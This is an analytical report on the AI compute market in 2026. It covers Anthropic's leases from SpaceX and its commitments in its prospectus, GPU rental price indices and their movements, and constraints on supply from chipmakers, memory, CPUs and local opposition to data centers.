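Those faults matter less for inference than for training. In a large training run, thousands of chips must keep exchanging results, so slow links or slow chips hold up the rest. A request from a Claude user needs only a small group of chips in one place, and another group can handle the next request. A site could therefore serve Claude well even if it was poorly suited to training Grok.

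### The growing SpaceX lease

Anthropic and SpaceX did not disclose the terms of their deal when they announced it on May 6, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Two weeks later, SpaceX filed for a stock market listing. The filing, as quoted by Willison (2026), gives a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion. By the time of the filing, the lease also covered part of Colossus II, a newer site.

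The final SpaceX prospectus, in June, put the number of chips at about 325,000. At $1.25 billion a month, that is about $5.30 per chip per hour, whether or not Anthropic uses the chips. The annual cost of $15 billion was more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025, and Epoch AI suspected that the company was paying a large premium.

Either side could end the lease with 90 days' notice after the first three months. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Musk as saying, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage. SpaceX had a legal reason to argue this, because a company must publish contracts on which its business substantially depends, and it did not want to publish this one.

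Anthropic and SpaceX expanded the lease several times between May and October. The table compares the terms in SpaceX's June prospectus with those in Anthropic's October prospectus.

| Term | June | October |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | $43.75 billion to $46.25 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End of lease | May 2029 | During 2029 |
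| Earliest date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |

Anthropic expected to have all the capacity in December. From then on, the SpaceX lease alone would cost about $37 billion a year, almost as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill for the third quarter, annualized.

SpaceX's accounts indicate how quickly Anthropic's use grew. One unnamed customer provided 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter and 34.5% (about $5.03 billion) in the third. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic in late October. Cape Fear Advisors noted that the third-quarter amount almost matches the $5.0 billion Anthropic spent on short-term compute in the same period. Neither company has confirmed the link, but if both figures describe the same lease, SpaceX received about half of Anthropic's compute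 spending that quarter.

Buying short-term compute was the expensive version of the cautious strategy in the invented example. In its prospectus, Anthropic gave short-term compute as a main reason for its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter. This is the strongest evidence that buying too little capacity in advance cost the company money. If Anthropic had signed more long-term contracts in 2025, it would have paid less per chip in the summer of 2026, but it would have owed that money even if the growth had not come.

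### The dispute over renewal

On November 11, posts on X claimed that Anthropic had told stock analysts it would not extend the SpaceX lease past the middle of 2027. Anthropic did not confirm this, according to *Anthropic要跑？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Musk replied that SpaceX would be happy to take the capacity back, but that he expected the opposite.

A few days later Musk said Anthropic had told him that it would very probably keep renting and wanted much more capacity. Seyfferth (2026), in *Musk*, puts the amount at another 10 GW. That is as much as SpaceX planned to add for all its customers in 2027, and about seven times Anthropic's total capacity at the end of 2025. A firm order of that size is hard to believe, though Anthropic may have asked about a large amount over several years.

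The research firm SemiAnalysis then reported that Anthropic might not renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200 chips, an older Nvidia model. 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026) reports that SpaceX had begun offering those chips to others from early 2027, at about $5 an hour each. At that price the cluster would rent for about $180 million a month, or 6% of the $3.1 billion fee. Anthropic could give up the cluster and still rent more from SpaceX overall, so SemiAnalysis and Musk could both be right.

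Anthropic and SpaceX both had reasons to influence how their deal was perceived. Anthropic was about to sell shares, and investors would have liked to hear that its most expensive compute was temporary. SpaceX needed large tenants for the data centers it was building. By December, Anthropic and Google together would be paying SpaceX about $4 billion a month under leases that either tenant could begin to cancel in 2027. On November 28, Musk said that Google had also expressed interest in renting more.

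Anthropic may eventually leave the SpaceX lease, since it plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available, according to its prospectus. Cape Fear Advisors expected it to drop the SpaceX lease first. However, the first chips under the April agreement with Google and Broadcom are due sometime in 2027, and many other contracts depend on financing or buildings that the suppliers may not yet have. If Anthropic left the lease by the middle of that year and those suppliers were late, it might have to ration Claude again.

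To leave by the end of June, Anthropic would have to give notice by about April 1. Until then it can see how fast demand grows and how much of its other capacity arrives, so it had little reason to decide in November. Anthropic seems more likely to withdraw partially, returning older chips and keeping newer ones, than to leave completely or take 10 GW more.

### Commitments in the prospectus

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments vary widely. In October, Forlini gave $542 billion to $567 billion for future compute and infrastructure. Kahn included chip leases and put the total as high as $750 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, rounded it to $800 billion. The amended prospectus of November 2 lists $895.4 billion for all commitments. The totals differ partly because they include different things and partly because Anthropic was still negotiating some deals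 when it wrote the first version of the prospectus.

Three cloud companies account for a large part of Anthropic's firm commitments. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments: Google gets $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. The Microsoft minimum is about 50% more than the $30 billion Azure deal Anthropic had listed in May. Payments are due only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so a data center delay harms Anthropic's customers more than its finances.

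About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is much less certain, because Anthropic or the supplier can still end the arrangement or because it depends on conditions such as financing, buildings or official permits. On the day of the listing, Patience wrote that Anthropic could cancel a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which had missed a deadline for its own lease. Another $44.6 billion, with the data center company Nscale, depended on financing that Nscale had not found.

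Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion of the total in the twelve months from October 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate. If sales stopped growing, payments on existing commitments would slightly exceed its revenue, before salaries and other expenses.

Anthropic can afford to lose money for a while. Mowshowitz estimates that it had $131 billion on hand before its listing, which Patience says raised about $81 billion. In hindsight, this cash makes the spring's caution look excessive, but Anthropic would have had to place the orders in 2025, and we don't know how much it could have raised then.

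Anthropic has tried to reduce the mismatch by getting customers to commit to future spending. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. Kahn reports that Anthropic now offers them lower token prices in return for multi-year contracts with minimum payments. At the end of June, it had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come, which is 4% of what it owes the three cloud companies.

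A program called Anthropic Direct changes how the company orders capacity. Partners find land and power and run the data centers, and Anthropic leases chips inside them. Anthropic secures the buildings early but waits to commit to chips until its "specific compute needs are more certain". This is a sensible solution to the problem in the invented example, because buildings and power take the longest to arrange and chips cost the most. Payments on leases signed from about the end of September total $125.2 billion over five years.

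Anthropic owns very little of this hardware. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year and, by June 30, had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies borrow to build the data centers, and their lenders rely on Anthropic's promise to pay rent, often backed by a richer company. Epoch AI counts about $15.2 billion of loans for 1.43 GW of data centers where Google has agreed to help if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

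Broadcom also lends Anthropic up to $42 billion at 9% interest to rent chips. Rijo explains that the interest is added to the debt instead of being due in cash. After five years, Anthropic would owe about $1.54 billion for each $1 billion it had borrowed. The loan lets Anthropic use the chips before it has earned the money for them, but makes slow growth more dangerous later.

### From 1.4 to 5 gigawatts

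In October, Parekh cited The Information's figures for Anthropic's expected capacity: 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028. Growth from 1.4 GW to 5 GW in a year would be faster than OpenAI's in 2025, when its capacity roughly tripled.

The agreements with published sizes and 2026 delivery dates account for only about 1.3 GW of the 3.6 GW increase. The remaining 2.3 GW or so must come from the larger SpaceX lease, from contracts without public delivery dates, or from capacity Anthropic has not announced. SpaceX cannot have supplied all of it, because it had only about 1.7 GW running in total at the end of September, including capacity for its own models, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

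The 5 GW is a forecast that outsiders cannot check. A gigawatt of contracted power also does not mean a gigawatt of working chips, because the supplier still has to install and connect them. Anthropic uses its own software to divide work among Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, which helps it use whatever arrives first. But Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies, which also sell their own AI products, could put their own needs ahead of its orders.

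### Anthropic's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's AI computing power the leading labs had at the end of 2025. It measured chips by how many H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would give the same peak speed. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of that year. If installation took three months, about 16 million were working.

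The shares in the table are Epoch AI's estimates divided by 16 million. For Google and Meta, the shares cover only the labs that build the most advanced models and are based on the assumption that each lab uses about half of its parent company's chips.

| Lab | H100 equivalents | Share of working compute |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under 2 million | About 12% |
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | 11% |
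| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 6% or more |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | About 1 million | About 6% |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | 4% |

The OpenAI estimate is the most reliable, because OpenAI had published its power capacity. For Anthropic, Epoch AI combined the 1.4 GW figure in OpenAI's memo with information about individual sites, including about 500,000 H100 equivalents at an Amazon campus in Indiana. By the memo's figure, Anthropic had about 70% of OpenAI's power capacity, but Anthropic's cloud bill was only about 40% as large. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, which could explain part of the gap. Cheaper chips could also explain part of it, since Amazon advertises Trainium as costing much less to use.

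The estimates also leave out chips that cloud companies use to run Claude or OpenAI's models for their own customers. Including them would raise each lab's estimate by roughly 25%, so Anthropic would still be well behind OpenAI. If installation took six months instead of three, only about 12 million H100 equivalents would have been working, and Anthropic's share would have been about 8%.

On any of these assumptions, the five labs together had less than half of the world's AI computing power. The rest ran social media feeds, other companies' models and many kinds of cloud work. Anthropic's shortage was therefore of chips it could rent at short notice, and SpaceX had a large group of them. Colossus 1 alone had the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, close to a third of Epoch AI's minimum estimate of Anthropic's total at the end of 2025.

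Anthropic may no longer be far behind OpenAI in computing capacity. Epoch AI cites forecasts of 5 to 6 GW for each company by the end of 2026. But both have grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and that cannot continue for long. In Epoch AI's illustration, if the two labs started with 20% of the world's computing power and quadrupled theirs every year while the total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as manufacturers can make chips and data center companies can install them.

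## Chip rents and the limits of hardware supply

Chip rents are a way to check the companies' explanations. Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub each had some reason to blame unpopular decisions on a shortage, but other customers also paid more to rent the same chips, which they probably wouldn't have done if chips had been plentiful.

The check is indirect for Anthropic because it runs much of Claude on Amazon's and Google's chips under long contracts, while most published rents are for Nvidia's chips, known as GPUs. But Nvidia designs the chips that provide more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to The Economist, and Anthropic turned to Nvidia chips in May when it needed capacity quickly.

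### What a chip-hour price measures

Chip rents are usually quoted per chip per hour. An index combines many of these prices into a single number, but customers rent on very different terms. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) divides the market by length of contract. Some customers rent by the hour or for up to three months, mostly from leftover capacity. Startups and smaller labs tend to sign for one to three years. The biggest labs take clusters of 24,000 chips or more for four or five years. Most of the money is in privately negotiated contracts.

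An index can use advertised prices or the prices of completed deals, which are harder to collect. Silicon Data (2025) launched a daily index for the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, that draws on a variety of rental platforms and adjusts for differences between the machines on offer. Ornn, another index company, tracks actual transactions, according to a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). The two methods can give different prices for the same chip on the same day without either being wrong. CF Benchmarks, which has its own H100 index, acknowledges that no single reference price is widely established.

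The choice makes a big difference. The table shows three H100 prices from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The composite index combines cloud and marketplace prices with a survey of contracts, and gives the largest clouds the most weight. The ranges cover the middle half of prices.

| Month | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20 to $3.00 | $1.45 to $1.95 |
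| November | $2.80 | $2.20 to $3.00 | $1.45 to $2.00 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20 to $3.00 | $1.50 to $2.05 |
| February | $2.83 | Sold out | $1.80 to $2.35 |
| March | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00 to $2.70 |
| April | No figure | Sold out | $2.10 to $2.70 |

The composite index did not reflect the shortage. It was the same in March as in November, while the midpoint price for one-year contracts rose by 36%. Companies that rent out chips on demand seldom change their prices, so they run out of chips when demand jumps. For that part of the market, SemiAnalysis considers the share of chips in use a better indicator than the price.

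Short-term rental prices can also swing much more than the average cost of computing power. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 chips, with 9,500 on long contracts at $3 an hour and 500 available by the day at the same rate. If demand for those 500 doubles, the daily rate might have to reach $9 an hour before enough customers give up. An index of daily rents would triple, but the average rent for all the chips would rise by only 10%, to $3.30. Adding another 500 chips would double the supply for daily renters while increasing the total by only 5%, so a modest amount of new capacity can also bring short-term rents down quickly.

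### A year of rising rents

Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age. In the first half of 2023, a one-year H100 contract cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour, and by October 2025 the midpoint had fallen to $1.70. It then rose to $2.35 by March 2026, though most people in the industry had expected it to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the B200 and B300, became available. The Economist put the increase in H100 rents since November at around 30%. SemiAnalysis' figures for one-year contracts imply 39% between November and April.

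Rents for older chips are the best price evidence that the shortage was real. Rising component costs can explain why a new server is expensive to rent, but they don't change what an owner already paid for an old one. Some H100 customers renewed at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier, even though much faster chips had since come out.

Prices may still have risen more than people's need for computing power would explain. Customers with on-demand chips held on to them even when prices went up, and some renters divided their clusters and sublet the parts. Cloud companies hurried to buy hardware before prices rose, and this buying pushed prices up. SemiAnalysis, which described all this, sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it gains from interest in a shortage. Its survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers is nevertheless one of the few sources on private contracts.

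Blackwell rents rose faster. The Decoder reported that an hour on a Blackwell chip cost $4.08 on Ornn's index in April, up 48% from $2.75 two months earlier. Tunguz, using the same index, gave $4.95 for the B200, up 114% from $2.31 in early March. Both figures can be right if the price dipped in late February and jumped again later in April, but the size of the increase depends on the starting week.

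Over those six weeks, the B200's premium over the older H200 grew from $0.28 to $1.80 an hour. That implies the H200's hourly rent rose 55%, from about $2.03 to $3.15. Tunguz linked the jumps in B200 rents to releases of major AI models. New models bring a rush of users, but releases have been so frequent that some would coincide with price jumps by chance.

Cloud companies also demanded longer commitments. In late 2025, CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20% and began requiring smaller customers to sign for three years instead of one. A startup that needed chips in the spring therefore had to bet on how much computing it would need in 2029, as Anthropic did on a larger scale.

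Prices kept rising after the spring. In July, Amazon raised the price of reserving its most powerful Nvidia machines by 20%, and ARPU argued that no company raises prices in a glut. By late November, B200 rents were 48% higher than in late August, according to Parekh, which implies an August price of about $6.10. Ornn's B200 index peaked on November 8 at nearly $10, twice its April level.

Anthropic was the company best known for running short of computing capacity, but its service improved while the market for short-term chip rentals tightened. It lifted the peak-hour limits on Claude Code in May, and its incidents fell sharply after July. The likely reason is that Anthropic had secured capacity under contract, partly by renting many working Nvidia chips, and smaller customers had to bid for what was left. Rents are good evidence that chips were scarce in general, but a poor guide to how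 severe the shortage was at any one company.

### The fall in November

According to Parekh, SemiAnalysis told clients on November 24 that it was starting to see "signs of a broader pricing cooldown". SpaceX had cut its asking price for small Blackwell clusters by 20% to 35%, from between $15 and $15.50 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12. SemiAnalysis also claimed in the same report that Anthropic would give up about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was already offering to others at about $5.

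That report is not public. 自由時報 noted on November 27 that neither company had confirmed it and that Anthropic's reason for giving up the chips was unclear. The next day Elon Musk said rents for small clusters were falling, which supports the claim about prices but not the one about Anthropic.

SpaceX's old price was unusually high. The table compares Ornn's late-November prices, as reported in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), with its peak and spring prices. The peak prices are calculated from the reported declines.

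| Chip | April | Peak | Late November | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | about $3.15 | about $7.80 on November 11 | $6.53 | 16% |
| B200 | $4.95 | about $9.95 on November 8 | $9.07 | 8.8% |
| B300 | no figure | about $14.30 in mid-October | $10.87 | 24% |

SpaceX had been asking for more than the B300's peak rent. Its new price range is close to what others were charging and, according to SemiAnalysis, to what Anthropic and Google already paid for large clusters. Small customers had been paying roughly 25% to 55% more than those two because they had few alternatives. This scarcity premium is reportedly mostly gone.

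The table shows that after the fall, the B200 still cost 83% more than in April, when newspapers were writing about a computing crisis, and the H200 cost about twice as much as it had then. Even SpaceX's $5 for an H200 was well above the April price.

Some rents soon rose again. In the week to November 28, the B200's rent rose 4.7% to $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Rents for the H100 and H200 also rose, while the B300's fell to $10.85. If these prices are comparable with Ornn's, the B200's rent had recovered about half of its loss.

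Stronger evidence of a fall came in early December. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reported SemiAnalysis' finding that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 had dropped 10% in November. (The GB300 combines the same generation of GPU with an Nvidia general-purpose processor.) The drop was the first monthly fall on record for most contract lengths. It matters more than a two-week fall in short-term rents because contracts make up most of the market.

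### Was there a glut?

Some observers thought there were now too many chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". Brokers also reported that some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Subletting alone is weak evidence of a surplus, because renters were also doing it in March, when chips were almost impossible to find. Falling rents make a surplus more plausible.

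In June, the bank JPMorgan estimated that manufacturers would ship 16.3 million new AI chips in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, up from 10.1 million in 2025. Annual growth in shipments would therefore slow from 61% in 2026 to 43% in 2027. Computing power would grow faster than the number of chips, because newer chips each do more work.

The better argument for a coming glut is about what customers can afford. Phillips (2026) pointed out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and chip rents had moved in opposite directions during the year. Parekh's figures show Anthropic's token prices falling 49% from late August while B200 rents rose 48%. A company that rented chips at the market rate and cut its token prices as fast as Anthropic would have needed about 2.9 times as many tokens from each chip-hour to cover the same share of its rent. Better chips and software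 can provide some of that increase. SemiAnalysis wrote in May that Blackwell chips could produce 30 times as many tokens per second as the previous generation had a year earlier. But a company that already uses Blackwell can't get that gain again, so rents could not keep rising at that rate for long.

Growth in customers' spending had also slowed. Paid token use rose 79% from October to November, but average prices fell 39%, so spending grew only 8%, compared with 40% the month before, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). One slow month is weak evidence of a lasting change. With rents at twice their April level, a general glut seems unlikely for now.

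#### A move to newer chips

Nvidia's next generation of chips is due in large numbers in 2027. SpaceX rents to its tenants mostly on short contracts, so it has good reason to cut prices before they can move to the faster chips. Anthropic's decision to give up H200s would also fit this explanation.

The B300, the newest of the three chips in the table, fell furthest in price, and it was still falling in the last week of November, when the H100, H200 and B200 rose. If customers were simply abandoning old chips, the oldest should have lost the most value. Customers planning to buy the best hardware may be waiting for the next generation, or many B300s may have reached the market at once. We can't tell which from prices alone.

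#### Chips freed by export rules

New US rules stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips through data centers in Southeast Asia. SemiAnalysis estimates that the rules left about 300 megawatts of capacity, previously leased to overseas customers, available for new tenants. At its ratio of about 24,000 GB300s per 50 megawatts, that would be about 144,000 chips.

This is less than the other new capacity SemiAnalysis identified. Nvidia is working with smaller cloud companies such as Firmus and GMI to bring more than 600 megawatts online, mostly on contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts and plans to offer capacity on short leases before it has tenants, although it will use some itself. The export rules may have had a disproportionate effect, because the capacity they affect already has an owner, who loses rent every month it stands empty.

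If the rules lowered rents, the shortage would ease for other buyers but worsen for the Chinese companies, which presumably still want the computing power and can no longer rent it there. The lower rents would not mean that the world needed fewer chips.

#### Only small clusters?

Musk argued that there were now two markets. Rents for large clusters with the fast connections needed for training were still rising, sometimes steeply, while clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper. SpaceX's average rent was rising, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026).

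The distinction makes technical sense, since a customer training a large model cannot replace one big cluster with ten small ones in different places. ARPU had already argued in the summer that "AI compute" is not a single commodity. Musk also advertised on X for GB300s to run SpaceX's Grok model, accepting only chips that were already switched on, so that the company could keep the part of its Colossus 2 site it had not rented out for its own training. SpaceX was cutting rents on some chips while looking for others, which would be odd if all computing power were interchangeable.

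However, Musk rents out chips and has a strong interest in high rents, and no public index covers large clusters separately. An average rent can also rise without any price going up, if a company rents out more of its expensive chips and fewer of its cheap ones. Musk's threshold of 5,000 chips is probably not the dividing line either. 华尔街见闻 reports that buyers can now reserve 20,000 GB300s from February 2027 and negotiate the price. SpaceX was also offering 50,000 H200s, ten times Musk's threshold, below the market rate. If those chips are at Colossus 1, the site Anthropic first rented from SpaceX, they may not count as a training cluster because the network there is aging.

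SemiAnalysis' explanation is more convincing. For most of 2026, labs and the largest cloud companies took almost all new capacity on contracts of around five years, so the few chips available for less than three years rented at distorted prices. Now that more capacity is available on these shorter terms, buyers can negotiate and more deals are going through. This can lower rents considerably even if total demand is still growing, as in the example of the 500 spare chips. Musk's insistence on chips that were already running fits this account, because the new supply mostly arrives in 2027, and the shortage seems to be easing more for next year's chips than for today's.

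Bank of America's analysts predicted in the spring that demand would exceed supply until at least 2029. One month of lower rents makes such a long shortage look less certain, though it does not refute the prediction.

### Why suppliers did not keep up

The Economist compared the capital spending of the five largest American builders of data centers, known as hyperscalers, with that of about 50 suppliers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers, networking gear and cooling equipment. Between 2024 and 2026, planned annual spending by the hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) rose 190%, from $234 billion to $677 billion, while the suppliers' rose 45%, from $153 billion to $223 billion. The suppliers' investment for every dollar the hyperscalers spent therefore fell from 65 cents to 33 cents.

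The comparison overstates the physical gap. A factory keeps producing for years after it is built, so output can grow even when investment does not. Suppliers can also switch existing factories from phones or cars to AI. Some of the hyperscalers' extra money went on higher prices for the same equipment. But spending $677 billion on data centers can't raise chip output beyond what the available machines can make. Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis told The Economist that there were not enough chips to fill the data centers under construction.

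Buyers' spending plans have continued to grow. 凤凰网 reports that SpaceX alone expects to spend $390 billion on computing in 2027, far more than all 50 suppliers combined planned to invest in 2026.

#### TSMC

Nvidia designs its chips but relies on TSMC to make them, and TSMC's most advanced factories were already running at full capacity in April. A factory takes two to three years to build, so one started in response to that spring's shortage would open in 2028 or 2029. To have a factory ready in time to help, TSMC would have had to start building it in 2023 or early 2024, before AI agents had created much demand.

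TSMC planned to invest about $55 billion in 2026, 34% more than the year before, and analysts expected $65 billion in 2027. The Economist saw TSMC as cautious because its investment had fallen from around half of sales in 2022 to a third. But that share fell partly because sales grew so fast, and TSMC was still expanding.

OpenAI's Sam Altman has urged TSMC to "just build more capacity", but he would not have to pay for a factory that nobody needed. Musk has gone further and announced a "Terafab", with Intel's help, that is meant to make more processing power each year than the whole chip industry does now. It is unlikely to start production before 2028, and then at a small fraction of that scale. It would also need advanced chipmaking machines that are in short supply.

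Amazon's own AI chips, which Anthropic uses heavily, were scarce as well. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in April that Trainium2 was nearly sold out and that customers had already reserved much of Trainium4, due in 2027. A company that designs its own chips must still wait for supply if they depend on the same few factories and memory makers as Nvidia's.

#### Memory

Most of the chips that run large AI models, including Nvidia's H100 and B200, use high-bandwidth memory, which sits close to the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the three big producers, had sold most of their 2026 supply by April. The Economist expected demand to exceed supply for at least three more years.

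Ordinary memory became expensive too. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices in the first quarter of 2026 for two common types were four to five times as high as a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, and some cloud companies postponed or abandoned new clusters because they no longer expected to earn enough from them. A memory shortage could therefore reduce the supply of rented chips within months, whereas fixing a shortage of factories takes years.

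In March, Google presented TurboQuant, an algorithm that reduces the memory AI needs, and memory companies' shares briefly fell. Because memory limits how many conversations a chip can handle at once, software like this can increase capacity without new hardware. It could also lead people to run longer agent sessions, which would use up the saving.

#### Ordinary processors

Agents have created a shortage of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips found in every computer. When an agent opens a file or runs a test, a CPU does that work. Morgan Stanley estimates that systems for agents need one CPU for every GPU, while chatbots need one for every twelve GPUs.

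Most data centers serve both, so the real increase is smaller than twelvefold. It still helped Intel, a leading CPU maker, more than double its market value in six months. Companies running agents need enough CPUs as well as GPUs, because tasks can be delayed waiting for a CPU even when GPUs are free.

### Opposition to data centers

In April, legislators in Maine voted to ban new data centers above 20 megawatts until November 2027. The governor vetoed the bill, but lawmakers in more than ten other states were considering similar measures. A 20-megawatt limit would still allow a data center with nearly 10,000 GB300s, but not one like Colossus 1, which is at least 15 times that size.

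By one count that The Economist cites, local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion worth of American data center projects in 2025. The total includes delayed projects as well as blocked ones, and the money would have been spent over several years, so it cannot be subtracted from the hyperscalers' annual spending. Much of the opposition is about electricity bills, so the war in the Gulf could strengthen it by raising energy prices. The backlash has also spread to other countries, including Ireland and Brazil.

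Local opposition to data centers is an unlikely cause of the shortage in spring 2026. If there were too few chips to fill the data centers already under construction, a few more buildings would not have helped much. However, the cloud company Vultr said buyers had claimed all the power at sites that already had it through 2026, so a developer refused permission in one town could not simply move to another and get power the same year.

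Local resistance may matter more from 2027, when chipmakers expect to ship many more chips. Brookings lists community opposition among the limits on how fast companies can build, along with power supply, permits and a shortage of electricians, plumbers and construction workers. These problems can make each other worse. A site that waits a year for a permit may lose its place in the queue for a grid connection, and chips ordered for it can end up on the rental market.
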